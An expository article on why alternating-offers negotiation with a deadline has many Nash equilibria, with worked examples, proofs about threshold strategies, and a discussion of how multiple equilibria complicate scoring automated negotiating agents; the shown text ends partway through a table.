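# Why Alternating-Offers Negotiation with a Deadline Has Many Nash Equilibria

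## The negotiation game: offers, deadlines and equilibrium

In a negotiation, two parties whose interests partly conflict try to agree on a deal that both prefer to no deal. Economists have treated negotiation as a mathematical problem since at least the mid-twentieth century. Computer scientists also write programs that negotiate for people or firms, a field called automated negotiation. Both disciplines rely heavily on a simple model in which two negotiators, or agents, take turns proposing complete deals until one accepts or a deadline passes. This game usually has many Nash equilibria, which are pairs of plans that neither agent can improve on by changing only its own plan. Different equilibria can lead to very different deals.

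The model's rules are called the alternating offers protocol, which is arguably the most influential protocol in the literature, according to *Principles of Automated Negotiation* (2014). Ingolf Ståhl first analysed it in 1972, for two people sharing a pie that they could cut in only a finite number of ways. In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein analysed the case where they could cut the pie anywhere. The finite version matters most here because a program usually negotiates over a list of possible contracts rather than a continuous quantity.

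### Offers and what they are worth

An offer is one possible deal that settles every point at issue, so "the price is 500" is not an offer if the delivery date is still open. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which founded modern bargaining theory, gives a simple example. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. They have no money and can only barter. Each of the nine objects can end up with either man, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible offers, including the one in which nothing changes hands.

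A utility is a number that expresses how much an agent values an offer. In Nash's example, Bill's utility for a bundle is the sum of his utilities for the objects in it, including 10 for the pen, 4 for the box and 2 for the book. Jack values the book at 4 and the pen at 1. An agent's reservation value is the utility it gets if the two make no deal. For Bill that is 12, the sum of his utilities for his own five objects, and for Jack it is 6. If Bill swaps his book for Jack's pen, Bill ends with 20 and Jack with 9, so both gain.

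Nash took his notion of utility from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who used numbers to describe a person's preferences among gambles as well as certain outcomes. This scale has no natural zero or unit, so multiplying all of an agent's utilities by three, or adding five to each, does not change the agent's preferences. A utility of 12 for one agent and 3 for the other therefore does not mean that the first is four times as happy, or even happier. Adding the two agents' utilities together needs further justification.

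A negotiation domain consists of a set of offers, the two agents' utilities for each offer, and their reservation values. The following domain has six offers and a reservation value of 2 for each agent.

| Offer | Utility to agent 1 | Utility to agent 2 | Pareto-optimal? | Individually rational? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 1 | yes | no |
| B | 12 | 3 | yes | yes |
| C | 7 | 6 | yes | yes |
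| D | 4 | 8 | yes | yes |
| E | 5 | 5 | no | yes |
| F | 1 | 10 | yes | no |

In the last two columns, an offer is dominated if some other offer is at least as good for both agents and better for at least one of them. It is Pareto-optimal if no other offer dominates it. C dominates E because agent 1 gets 7 instead of 5 and agent 2 gets 6 instead of 5. Every offer except E is Pareto-optimal. Agent 1's utility falls and agent 2's rises at each step from A to B, C, D and F, so any move among these offers that helps one agent hurts the other.

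A Pareto-optimal offer can still leave an agent worse off than walking away. Offers A and F are both Pareto-optimal, but A gives agent 2 only 1 and F gives agent 1 only 1, when either agent could get 2 by walking away. An offer is individually rational if it gives each agent strictly more than its reservation value, so an offer worth exactly 2 to either agent would fail. B, C, D and E meet this condition. Offers that are both Pareto-optimal and individually rational are called eligible, and in this domain they are B, C and D.

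Nash assumed that the bargainers could also agree to a lottery between deals, which fills the gaps between the points on a graph of their utilities. A fair coin toss between B and D, for instance, would be worth 8 to agent 1 and 5.5 to agent 2 on average. The six-offer domain contains no such deal. If agent 2 wants more than B gives, the smallest concession agent 1 can make with an eligible offer is C, which lowers agent 1's utility by 5.

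### Taking turns until the deadline

The protocol itself takes four steps to describe.

1. Agent 1 proposes an offer from the list.
2. Agent 2 either accepts, which ends the negotiation with that offer as the deal, or rejects it by proposing an offer of its own.
3. Agent 1 then has the same choice about agent 2's offer, and the two go on alternating in this way.
4. If the deadline arrives before either has accepted, there is no deal and each agent gets its reservation value.

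An agent can accept only the most recent offer. If it rejected C in the second round and wants it in the fifth, it must propose C itself or hope that the other agent does so again. Agents may repeat offers as often as they like. They cannot argue, explain or sign side agreements, so they can communicate only through their offers. In the basic version, delay does not reduce payoffs, so C is worth 7 to one agent and 6 to the other whether they agree on it immediately or at the last moment.

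The deadline can take two forms. One is a limit on rounds. Each proposal counts as one round, and the rules fix the number of rounds in advance, so both agents know from the start who will make the last proposal. It is agent 1 if the limit is odd and agent 2 if it is even. The agent that receives the last proposal cannot make a counter-offer and can only accept or leave with its reservation value. Some theorists hold that only credible refusals should count, and they reason backwards from this final choice.

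When the deadline is a limit on clock time, such as three minutes, the agents can exchange as many proposals as they can fit in, and neither knows who will make the last one. An offer sent with half a second left may be the final one, may leave the other agent just enough time to make a counteroffer, or may arrive too late.

*Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control* (Ma and Manove, 1993) models this uncertainty. Two players divide a surplus before a deadline, but each offer takes a random amount of time to arrive. In equilibrium, the players stall at first, make and reject offers later on, and reach agreement late if at all. Sometimes they miss the deadline and lose the surplus, even though both are playing as well as they can. The average division is close to even, but this result assumes a divisible surplus and a particular kind of random delay, so it does not carry over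 directly to a list of six offers. The risk of running out of time by accident is more general, and a fixed number of rounds removes it. A round limit is therefore much easier to analyse, and it is the natural choice for the six-offer domain.

### Strategies and equilibrium

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan that fixes what an agent does after every possible history of offers, including histories that the agent does not expect and even those that its own earlier choices rule out. This is stricter than the everyday meaning, under which something like "start high and give way slowly" counts as a negotiating strategy.

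Such plans get large very quickly. In the six-offer domain with a limit of three proposals, agent 1 makes the first and third proposals, and agent 2 makes the second and then accepts or rejects the third. Agent 1's strategy must specify one of 6 opening offers and a response to each of the 36 possible pairs of opening offer and counter-offer. Each response is one of 7 (accept, or propose any of the six offers), so agent 1 has 6 × 7³⁶ strategies, or about 1.6 × 10³¹. Agent 2 has around 10⁷⁰. These plans don't need to be written out in full, because a short rule such as "accept anything worth at least 7, otherwise propose C" defines one completely.

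Plans must be complete because an agent's choice depends on what it thinks would happen if it chose differently. For example, we can't tell whether agent 2 should accept B unless the plan covers what agent 1 would do after a rejection.

A best response is a strategy that gives an agent the highest utility it can get against a particular strategy of the other agent. Suppose that agent 2 plans to accept the first offer worth more than its reservation value of 2. Agent 1 would get 14 from A, but agent 2 would reject that offer. The most agent 1 can get is 12, which it gets by opening with B. Any strategy that opens with B is therefore a best response, because agent 2 accepts immediately and the rest of agent 1's plan is never used.

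A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. In symbols, write u₁(s₁, s₂) for the utility that agent 1 receives when the agents follow strategies s₁ and s₂, and u₂(s₁, s₂) for agent 2's. The pair (s₁, s₂) is a Nash equilibrium if

u₁(s₁, s₂) ≥ u₁(t₁, s₂) for every strategy t₁ open to agent 1, and

u₂(s₁, s₂) ≥ u₂(s₁, t₂) for every strategy t₂ open to agent 2.

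The equilibrium is pure if neither strategy involves randomisation. Two pure strategies produce a single sequence of offers and therefore a single result, either a particular deal or no deal. The inequalities allow ties, so an agent in equilibrium may well have other strategies that would serve it equally well, but it has none that would serve it better.

In this three-round example, agent 2 again accepts anything above 2. Agent 1 plans to open with B, accept nothing worth less than 7, and propose C if agent 2 rejects B. Agent 1's plan is a best response, since it gets 12. Agent 2's plan is not, because accepting B gives it 3, while it could counter with F, which agent 1 would reject, and then accept C for 6. The pair is therefore not an equilibrium. Agent 2 would gain by changing its plan because agent 1 would then offer C, a step the two agents would never reach if agent 2 kept to its original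 plan.

### What each side knows

All of this assumes that each agent knows the other side's utilities and reservation value as well as its own. Nash stated this assumption openly as one of several idealisations. He supposed that the two bargainers are highly rational and equally skilled, that each can compare his own desires accurately, and that each fully knows the other's tastes.

In practice the last condition often fails. A buyer seldom knows the lowest price a seller would take, and the seller has good reason to hide it. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025), a paper on negotiating programs, describes incomplete information and limited time as frequent conditions of automated negotiation. Much of the work of building such programs goes into coping with incomplete information. *Introduction to Automated Negotiation*, an open textbook by de Jonge (2025), has a chapter on opponent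 modelling, which means estimating what the other side wants.

Theorists assume full knowledge partly for convenience. Without that assumption, a model has to specify what each agent believes about the other's utilities, usually as a probability for every utility table the other might have, and the results then depend on those beliefs. A better reason is that full knowledge separates the difficulty of not knowing what the other side wants from the difficulty of wanting different things. A program with a perfect model of its opponent would still face the second difficulty. If the theory allows more than one outcome even when both agents know everything, better opponent modelling alone will not narrow the outcomes to one. But the assumption does not justify predicting that real negotiators, who know less, will reach an equilibrium.

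Nash's paper, which Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein call "path-breaking" in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, sought a definite solution to the bargaining problem. By a solution, Nash meant a determination of "the amount of satisfaction each individual should expect to get", and he relied on his idealisations to reach one.

In the six-offer domain, the question is which of three offers, B, C or D, two rational agents should agree on. Agent 1 prefers them in that order, and Agent 2 in the reverse order. Both know each other's rankings, and both know that if they miss the deadline each will get 2, which is worse for either of them than any of the three offers.

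## Why every Pareto-optimal, individually rational offer can be an equilibrium

Each of B, C and D is the result of some Nash equilibrium, so the concept does not determine which of them the agents should agree on. Theorem 4 in the August 2026 version of de Jonge's textbook establishes this for finite domains in general. In the terms used here, the theorem is as follows.

Let T be an eligible offer in a finite negotiation domain. If the deadline is late enough, the alternating offers protocol has a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium that ends in agreement on T or on an offer that gives each agent the same utility as T.

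A domain therefore has at least one equilibrium for each eligible pair of utilities. The equilibrium constructed in the proof uses behaviour common in negotiating programs, which make high demands at first and then concede step by step.

### Two agents that concede to the same point

Each agent follows a threshold strategy, in which it concedes down to a fixed utility level by the deadline and never proposes or accepts an offer below that level. The level is the agent's own utility for the target offer T, which is u₁(T) for agent 1 and u₂(T) for agent 2.

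Agent 1 lists every offer worth at least u₁(T) to it, from best to worst, with T last. It proposes these offers in order, one per turn, and keeps proposing T after reaching it. It accepts any proposal worth at least u₁(T) and rejects all others. Agent 2 does the same with its own utilities. These rules define complete strategies, and neither agent randomises.

The proof has three steps.

1. Any agreement must have the target's utilities. An offer becomes a deal only if one agent proposes it and the other accepts it, and neither agent does either with an offer below its level. So if they agree on some offer x, then u₁(x) ≥ u₁(T) and u₂(x) ≥ u₂(T). If either inequality were strict, x would dominate T, which is impossible because T is Pareto-optimal. Both must therefore be equalities.

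2. The agents do reach agreement. Each list is finite and ends with T. Unless the agents have already agreed, one of them eventually proposes T, and the other accepts because T is worth exactly its level.

3. Neither agent gains by changing its own strategy. Suppose agent 1 switches to something else while agent 2 keeps to its plan. If the result is no deal, agent 1 gets its reservation value, which is less than u₁(T) because T is individually rational. If the result is a deal x, then u₂(x) ≥ u₂(T), since agent 2 never agrees to less. Were u₁(x) greater than u₁(T), x would again dominate T. So agent 1 gets at most u₁(T), which it was getting already. The same reasoning with the names swapped covers agent 2.

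The last step holds however the deviating agent plays, even if it bluffs, stalls, repeats itself or randomizes. Any offer it prefers to the target is worse for the other agent, who refuses it.

### Offer C, round by round

With C as the target, agent 1's level is 7 and its list is A, B, C. Agent 2's level is 6 and its list is F, D, C. Offer E is worth 5 to each agent, so it is on neither list. The negotiation then goes like this.

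| Round | Proposal | Worth to the receiving agent | Least it will accept | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 proposes A | 1 | 6 | reject |
| 2 | Agent 2 proposes F | 1 | 7 | reject |
| 3 | Agent 1 proposes B | 3 | 6 | reject |
| 4 | Agent 2 proposes D | 4 | 7 | reject |
| 5 | Agent 1 proposes C | 6 | 6 | accept |

Neither agent could have done better against the other's strategy. Agent 2 will agree only to C, D or F, which are worth 7, 4 and 1 to agent 1. Agent 1 would get 2 without a deal, so the most it can get is 7. Agent 1 will agree only to A, B or C, which are worth 1, 3 and 6 to agent 2, so agent 2 cannot get more than 6.

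Agent 1 prefers B, which is worth 12 to it. Agent 2 would get 3 from B and only 2 from no deal, but it plans to refuse anything below 6. If agent 1 holds out for B, there is no deal and agent 1 gets 2. Agent 2 would likewise end up with no deal if it held out for D. Each agent settles for C because the other plans to refuse anything worse for itself than C. In this equilibrium, neither finds out whether the other would have kept to its plan at the last moment.

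The same construction works for the other two eligible offers.

| Target | Agent 1's level | Agent 2's level | Deals agent 2 will agree to | Deals agent 1 will agree to | Round of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 12 | 3 | B, C, D, E, F | A, B | 3 |
| C | 7 | 6 | C, D, F | A, B, C | 5 |
| D | 4 | 8 | D, F | A, B, C, D, E | 4 |

In every row, the target is the only offer that both agents will accept. It is also the best offer for each agent among those the other will accept.

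Both agents' levels have to be set for the same offer. If agent 1 plays for B while agent 2 plays for D, they never agree and each gets 2. That pair of strategies is not an equilibrium, because agent 1 could get 4 by accepting D, and agent 2 could get 3 by accepting B. The theorem guarantees an equilibrium for each target, but it does not explain how two agents who cannot talk beforehand would come to aim at the same one.

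### How much time the agents need

The theorem requires a long enough deadline because agents that concede one offer at a time need time to reach the target. For the strategies above, the deadline is always long enough if it allows as many rounds as there are offers.

In a domain with N offers, one of the agents proposes T by round N, provided no other offer has exactly the same two utilities as T. Let n₁ and n₂ be the lengths of the agents' lists. The lists have only T in common, so n₁ + n₂ ≤ N + 1. Agent 1 proposes in odd rounds and reaches T in round 2n₁ − 1, while agent 2 reaches T in round 2n₂. If n₁ ≤ n₂, then 2n₁ − 1 ≤ n₁ + n₂ − 1 ≤ N. If n₁ > n₂, then 2n₂ ≤ n₁ + n₂ − 1 ≤ N. Six rounds are therefore enough for six offers, and in the table B, C and D need only three, five and four.

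Many programs take longer than this to reach agreement because they are also selective about which proposals they accept. A common rule is to accept a proposal only if it is at least as good as the one the agent would make next. If B is the target and agent 2 follows this rule, it proposes F, D, C and E before it will accept B, so agreement comes in round 9 instead of round 3. The equilibrium still holds if the deadline is after round 9.

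The agents do not have to concede gradually, however. Suppose that agent 1 proposes C in every turn and accepts anything worth at least 7, while agent 2 proposes C in every turn and accepts anything worth at least 6. Agent 1 opens with C and agent 2 accepts, which ends the negotiation. The third step of the proof still applies, since it uses only the minimum value each agent insists on, so this pair of strategies is an equilibrium even with a limit of one round. A shorter deadline therefore does not reduce the number of possible agreements, as long as there is time for one proposal and a reply.

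So at least two different equilibria end in C, one slow and one immediate, and in fact there are far more. In the immediate version with a limit of three rounds, agent 1 always opens with C, so its plan can specify any reply in the 30 histories where it opened with something else. That gives 7³⁰ versions of the plan, or about 2 × 10²⁵, each of which forms an equilibrium with agent 2's strategy and ends in C. The number of different results is therefore more informative than the number of strategy pairs.

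### Why neither side can end up below its reservation value

Without individual rationality, the last step of the proof fails. Suppose the agents aim at A, which is Pareto-optimal but worth only 1 to agent 2. Agent 2 can find no better deal that agent 1 will agree to, but it can refuse A, let the deadline pass and get 2.

No other strategies can make A an equilibrium result either. Agent 2 can always reject every proposal and propose only F, which gives it 10 if agent 1 accepts and 2 otherwise. This guarantees agent 2 at least 2 whatever agent 1 does, so an equilibrium cannot leave it with 1. Agent 1 can protect itself against F in the same way by proposing only A.

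The theorem would also hold for a Pareto-optimal offer worth exactly 2 to agent 2, since Nash equilibrium allows ties. The strict definition of individual rationality excludes such offers, which depend on agent 2 accepting a deal that is no better for it than walking away.

### Dominated offers can be equilibria too

The theorem shows that Pareto optimality and individual rationality are together sufficient for an offer to be an equilibrium result, but Pareto optimality is not necessary. Suppose both agents propose only E and accept only E. Agent 1 opens with E, agent 2 accepts, and each gets 5. If only one agent changes its plan, the result is still either E or no deal, which is worth only 2. Neither agent can gain by changing its plan, so these strategies form a Nash equilibrium, even though both agents would be better off with C.

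Any individually rational offer can be an equilibrium outcome. If each agent refuses every other offer, the other agent can get only that offer or its reservation value, and the offer is at least as good. In the six-offer domain, B, C, D and E are therefore all equilibrium outcomes.

Agent 2's strategy in the E equilibrium is odd because it plans to accept E, which gives it 5, and refuse C, which would give it 6. This refusal doesn't lower agent 2's utility because agent 1 never proposes C, and agent 1 never proposes C because agent 2 would refuse it. A purchasing clerk who may sign only the company's standard contract behaves like this, and so does a badly written program that checks whether a proposal matches a stored deal instead of checking what it is worth. The plan is hard to defend for an agent that can compare utilities and is free to act on them.

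Threshold strategies exclude such plans, since an agent that will accept 5 will also accept 6. If both agents follow threshold strategies aimed at E, each has a level of 5. Agent 1's list is then A, B, C, E and agent 2's is F, D, C, E. Agent 1 offers C in round 5, and agent 2 accepts because C is worth 6 to it. They agree before either offers E, and both do better than they would with E. This pair of strategies is an equilibrium that ends in C. C is the equilibrium result whenever agent 1's level is above 4 and at most 7 and agent 2's is above 3 and at most 6. If agent 1 were willing to go down to 4, agent 2 could hold out for D, and if agent 2 were willing to go down to 3, agent 1 could hold out for B.

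C replacing E here is an example of a general result. When two threshold strategies form a Nash equilibrium and lead to an agreement, the agreement is always Pareto-optimal, provided each agent has at least one turn to propose.

Let the agents' levels be m₁ and m₂, and suppose they agree on x. Agent 2 agreed to x, so u₂(x) ≥ m₂. Agent 2 would also have accepted any other offer worth at least m₂ to it, so agent 1 could have proposed any of these. Since agent 1 cannot gain by changing its strategy, x must be the best of these offers for agent 1. By the same argument, x must be the best offer for agent 2 among those worth at least m₁ to agent 1.

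Suppose some offer y dominated x. Then u₂(y) ≥ u₂(x) ≥ m₂, so agent 1 could have obtained y, and therefore u₁(y) ≤ u₁(x). Likewise, u₁(y) ≥ u₁(x) ≥ m₁, so agent 2 could have obtained y, and therefore u₂(y) ≤ u₂(x). Neither agent prefers y to x, so y does not dominate x, a contradiction.

If an agent demands more at first and lowers its demand to its final level only later, the other agent must wait before proposing the offer it wants. The proof then requires that the other agent still have a turn left after the demand has dropped. If the deadline comes before the first agent finishes conceding, the agents can end up with a dominated deal.

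One threshold agent is nearly enough to produce this result. If agent 2 accepts anything worth at least 5 and agent 1 plays a best response, agent 1 will propose C rather than E. Agent 1's threshold matters only when agent 1 is indifferent between two offers and might choose the one that is worse for agent 2.

### No deal can be an equilibrium

When agents use threshold strategies, any equilibrium agreement is Pareto-optimal, but the agents may not reach one. Suppose agent 1 holds out for A, its favourite, with a level of 14, and agent 2 holds out for F with a level of 10. They propose A and F in turn until the deadline passes without agreement, and each gets 2.

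Neither agent can do better by changing its strategy alone. Agent 2 will agree only to F, which is worth 1 to agent 1, less than the 2 it gets from no deal. Agent 1 will agree only to A, which is worth 1 to agent 2. Both would gain if they gave way together, to C for example, but a Nash equilibrium requires only that neither can gain alone. Both agents like this equilibrium less than any of the four individually rational offers.

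Breakdown is an equilibrium only when each agent's demand leaves the other no better off than walking away. When agent 1 held out for B and agent 2 for D, each demand left the other agent more than its reservation value, so each could gain by giving in. Nash's demand game, in which the two sides name their demands once and simultaneously, also has equilibria that end in breakdown.

Whether breakdown can be an equilibrium also depends on the list of offers, because the protocol requires an agent that does not accept to propose something. Without A and F, every remaining offer is worth at least 3 to each agent. Agent 2 could then get more than 2 by accepting any opening proposal from agent 1, so no pair of strategies that ends without a deal can be an equilibrium in this four-offer domain. Most real domains contain some offer that is unacceptable to one side, such as an absurdly high price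 from a seller.

With all six offers available, the negotiation can end in seven ways, one for each offer and one for no deal. Five of these, B, C, D, E and no deal, are Nash equilibrium results. A and F are not, because A is worse than no deal for one agent and F is worse than no deal for the other, and either agent can refuse to deal.

### How many is many?

Suppose a seller would accept any price above €300 for a machine, a buyer would pay any price below €500, and prices are in whole euros. Every price from €301 to €499 is individually rational. Each is also Pareto-optimal, since a different price only moves money from one side to the other. There are 199 such prices, so the negotiation has at least 199 equilibria, each with a different price.

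If the two sides haggle in cents, the number rises to 19,999, though nothing important about the sale has changed. The count therefore partly reflects the size of the price steps. The spread of outcomes is a better measure of the difficulty. The sale creates a gain of €200, and in equilibrium the seller might get €1 of it or €199.

Dominated offers appear once the two sides negotiate over something besides price. Suppose the seller can also choose between normal and early delivery, and early delivery costs the seller €10 more and is worth €30 more to the buyer. Then normal delivery at any price is worse for both than early delivery at €20 more, because each side gains €10 from the change. With early delivery, the individually rational prices run from €311 to €529, which makes 219 eligible offers. The 199 individually rational offers with normal delivery are all dominated, but each can still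 be an equilibrium result if both sides refuse every other offer. Threshold strategies would lead to early delivery, but they would not determine the price.

Bill and Jack's barter gives a count for a domain without prices. These are Nash's utilities for all nine objects.

| Object | Owner | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
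| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

Of the 512 ways to distribute the objects, 206 give both players more than their reservation values, which are 12 for Bill and 6 for Jack. Only 11 of those are Pareto-optimal, and they produce six different pairs of utilities.

| Bill's utility | Jack's utility | Number of offers |
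|---|---|---|
| 28 | 8 | 3 |
| 26 | 10 | 1 |
| 24 | 11 | 1 |
| 20 | 12 | 3 |
| 18 | 13 | 1 |
| 14 | 14 | 2 |

In the deals at the top, Jack gets the book and two of the whip, bat and hat, and Bill gets everything else. In those at the bottom, Bill gets only the pen and either the box or the toy. The barter has 206 individually rational offers that could each be an equilibrium result. Threshold strategies cut these to 11, which excludes many wasteful deals. But among the 11, Bill's gain over his reservation value still ranges from 2 to 16, and Jack's from 2 to 8.

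### When only one eligible offer exists

Some domains have only one eligible offer. If the six-offer domain had a seventh offer worth 15 to agent 1 and 11 to agent 2, that offer would dominate all the others. The agents' interests would then coincide, and their only problem would be to find that offer, which can still be hard when neither knows the other's utilities.

High reservation values can have the same effect. If ending without a deal were worth 5 to each agent instead of 2, B would be worse than no deal for agent 2, D would be worse than no deal for agent 1, and E would give neither agent any gain. Only C would be individually rational.

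More generally, a finite domain has exactly one eligible offer when one individually rational offer dominates all the others. If both reservation values are 4, for instance, C and E are individually rational, but C dominates E, so C is the only eligible offer.

A finite domain with at least one individually rational offer has at least one eligible offer. If an individually rational offer is dominated, the offer that dominates it is also individually rational, because neither agent is worse off under it. Each move to a dominating offer makes at least one agent better off and neither worse off, so repeated moves never return to an earlier offer. Because the domain is finite, the moves must end at an individually rational offer that no other offer dominates. A domain with no individually rational offer, such as a sale in which the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum, has no eligible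 offers.

The equilibrium outcome need not be unique even when only one offer is eligible. With reservation values of 4, the agents could still both insist on E, or hold out for A and F until time ran out. But if both follow threshold strategies in equilibrium and reach a deal worth more to each than walking away, that deal must be C.

### Rubinstein's pie

The idea behind the theorem is older than automated negotiation. In a 1982 paper, Rubinstein noted that every division of a pie is the result of some Nash equilibrium. In his game, which has no deadline, the players take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1, and delay makes any share less valuable to them.

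A division that gives player 1 a share x and player 2 the remaining 1 − x is an equilibrium outcome if both players always propose it and accept only proposals that give them at least their share of it. Player 1 opens with this division and player 2 accepts at once. If player 1 asked for more, player 2 would refuse, and if player 2 refused the opening proposal, it would lose time and get no larger share later. Since x can be any number from 0 to 1, there are infinitely many equilibria.

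These are the strategies that propose the target at once, applied to dividing a pie. Gradual concession would waste value through delay, so immediate agreement is the natural version here. In *Bargaining and markets*, Osborne and Rubinstein (1990) built a theory of bargaining on games like this one, which model time explicitly, and applied it to decentralised markets.

In teaching slides on multi-agent systems, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) use an even more lopsided example, with no limit on the number of rounds. Agent 1 always demands the whole pie and rejects every proposal from agent 2. The two will never agree unless agent 2 accepts, so it should accept, and it has no reason to wait past the first round. Wooldridge et al. extend this argument to any division that agent 1 might insist on, as long as agent 2 knows agent 1's strategy, and conclude that the game has infinitely many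 Nash equilibria, all Pareto-optimal.

The conclusion about Pareto optimality is right for the equilibria in the example, because every division that uses up the pie is Pareto-optimal. One player can get more only if the other gets less. For the same reason, the pie example doesn't show the role of Pareto optimality in the theorem for finite domains, where the list of offers may include one like E.

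Not every Nash equilibrium of the game is Pareto-optimal. Suppose that both agents get nothing if they fail to agree, and that each always demands the whole pie and rejects every offer. Neither can gain by giving in, since accepting the other's demand also yields nothing. If delay makes a deal worth less, some equilibria that end in a deal are also inefficient. For example, both agents might demand the whole pie and reject every offer for the first two rounds, then agree on half each in the third. An agent could settle earlier only by giving up the whole pie, but both would have been better off agreeing on the same halves in the first round.

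Rubinstein considered some of these equilibria less reasonable than others. He reduced the infinitely many divisions to one by allowing only threats of refusal that a player would want to carry out.

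## What many equilibria mean for scoring a negotiating agent

Nash equilibrium is an excellent standard for judging programs that play chess, Go or two-player poker. Most of its usefulness as a standard depends on these games being zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses. Negotiation is not zero-sum, so equilibrium is a much less useful standard for judging how well a program negotiates.

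### What equilibrium guarantees in a zero-sum game

A zero-sum game can also have many equilibria, but they all give player 1 the same utility. This utility is the value of the game, which *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) describes as the expected outcome of optimal play. Equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable, so if player 1 takes its strategy from one equilibrium and player 2 from another, the resulting pair is an equilibrium too.

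Both facts have a short proof. Let (s₁, s₂) and (t₁, t₂) be equilibria of a zero-sum game. Then

u₁(s₁, s₂) ≥ u₁(t₁, s₂) ≥ u₁(t₁, t₂).

The left-hand inequality holds because s₁ is a best response to s₂. The right-hand one holds because t₂ is a best response to t₁, and what is best for player 2 is worst for player 1. Swapping the two equilibria gives

u₁(t₁, t₂) ≥ u₁(s₁, t₂) ≥ u₁(s₁, s₂).

The two lines form a closed chain of inequalities, so all four utilities are equal. The mixed pair (s₁, t₂) is an equilibrium because player 1 can get no more than the value against t₂, and player 2 cannot hold player 1 below the value against s₁.

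An equilibrium strategy therefore guarantees at least the value of the game against every opponent. To score a program, a researcher can find the opponent that lowers its payoff most and measure how far that payoff falls below the value. If the shortfall is zero, no opponent can push the program below the value. The researcher never has to specify which opponents the program will meet. Few games can be scored this way. *Zero Sum Games* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001) presents games with directly opposed preferences as one of the limited classes whose equilibria theorists can say something general about.

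In the six-offer domain, agent 1 gets 12 in an equilibrium that ends in B, 7 in one that ends in C and 4 in one that ends in D, so agent 1 has no single equilibrium payoff. It can guarantee itself only 2, since agent 2 might reject every proposal and propose only F. A worst-case test would give the top score to an agent 1 that always proposes A and rejects every offer, because no opponent can push it below 2, even though it will never reach a deal with anyone who would rather walk away than accept A.

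Two agents dividing a pie can share an interest in reaching a deal, so calling the scenario "zero-sum" can mislead. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which has run tournaments for negotiating programs since 2010, uses this scenario as one of its tests. In its rules, ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2024* (2023) calls the scenario zero-sum because one agent gets x and the other gets 1 − x. That is true of the possible agreements, but not of a breakdown. If the reservation values are 0.2 each, both agents prefer an even split to no deal, and the guarantees for zero-sum games do not apply.

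### Mixing strategies from different equilibria

The two agents may aim at different equilibria. Using the threshold strategies for B, C and D, agent 1 can insist on at least 12, 7 or 4, and agent 2 on at least 3, 6 or 8. The table lists the deals both would accept.

| | Agent 2 insists on 3 | Agent 2 insists on 6 | Agent 2 insists on 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 insists on 12** | B (equilibrium) | no deal | no deal |
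| **Agent 1 insists on 7** | B or C | C (equilibrium) | no deal |
| **Agent 1 insists on 4** | B, C, D or E | C or D | D (equilibrium) |

Only the three pairs on the diagonal are equilibria. In the three pairs above it, the agents together demand too much and each gets only 2, although each agent's strategy is part of some equilibrium. If agent 1 insists on 12 and agent 2 on 8, an observer could not find a mistake by looking at either strategy alone.

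Below the diagonal, the agents demand less than they could, so several deals are acceptable to both. Which one they reach depends on details that the thresholds don't specify. If agent 1 starts and both agents concede step by step and accept anything that meets their level, they agree on B when agent 2 insists on only 3, and on D when agent 1 insists on 4 and agent 2 on 6. If each also declines any proposal worse than the one it would make next, they agree on C in all three cases. None of these pairs is an equilibrium, because whichever deal they reach, at least one agent could have done better by insisting on more.

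A calculation shows how the problem grows with the number of eligible offers. We can number these offers from 1, agent 1's favourite, to n, agent 2's favourite, assuming that no two have the same utilities. Each agent independently picks one as its target, with every offer equally likely, and plays the threshold strategy for it. If agent 1 picks i and agent 2 picks j, agent 1 will agree to offers 1 to i, and agent 2 will agree to offers j to n. These ranges overlap when j ≤ i, and the agents will then reach a deal if they have enough time.

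When i < j, no offer suits both, because such an offer would dominate offer i, which is Pareto-optimal. Of the n² possible pairs of targets, n(n − 1)/2 have i < j, so the probability of breakdown is

n(n − 1)/2 ÷ n² = (n − 1)/(2n).

This is 1/3 with three eligible offers, as in the table. It is 5/12, or about 42 per cent, for the six pairs of utilities in Bill and Jack's barter, and 49.5 per cent with 100 eligible offers. The chance that both agents pick the same target is only 1/n.

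Real negotiators do not pick their targets at random. If both lean towards the middle of the list, they will reach agreement more often, and an agent that adjusts to its opponent can avoid many breakdowns. But the definition of Nash equilibrium treats all n targets alike, so a preference for the middle must have another source. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* uses a similar case, in which two players independently propose how to split $100 in whole dollars, to show how multiple equilibria make prediction harder.

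### Checking the outcome

A researcher might check only whether some equilibrium leads to the final outcome. This test is very weak in the six-offer domain, since only A and F fail and even ending without a deal passes. If the researcher allows only threshold strategies and requires an agreement, E fails as well. The test then checks only that the deal is Pareto-optimal and individually rational.

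Utilities of (12, 3) and (4, 8) both pass the test. They are the worst and best eligible results for agent 2, so a firm that had paid for agent 2 would want to know which one it was getting. The test is even weaker in pie-splitting, where Wooldridge and colleagues find an equilibrium for every division, so any agreement that uses the whole pie will pass.

The deal also gives a researcher little information about the strategies behind it. If agent 1 insists on 7, agent 2 insists on 3, and they settle on B, the deal is an equilibrium outcome, but agent 2 gets 3 points fewer than it could have, because agent 1 would have agreed to C. If agent 1 had insisted on 12, B would have been the best deal agent 2 could get. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher has to know what agent 1 would have done if agent 2 had refused B.

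### Measuring against a stated opponent

A best-response gap uses that information. It is the highest utility any strategy could get against a particular opponent, minus the utility the agent got. The next table gives agent 1's utility, with the gap in brackets, when both agents concede step by step and accept any offer that meets their level.

| Agent 1's strategy | Agent 2 insists on 3 | Agent 2 insists on 6 | Agent 2 insists on 8 |
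|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| Insist on 12 | 12 (0) | 2 (5) | 2 (2) |
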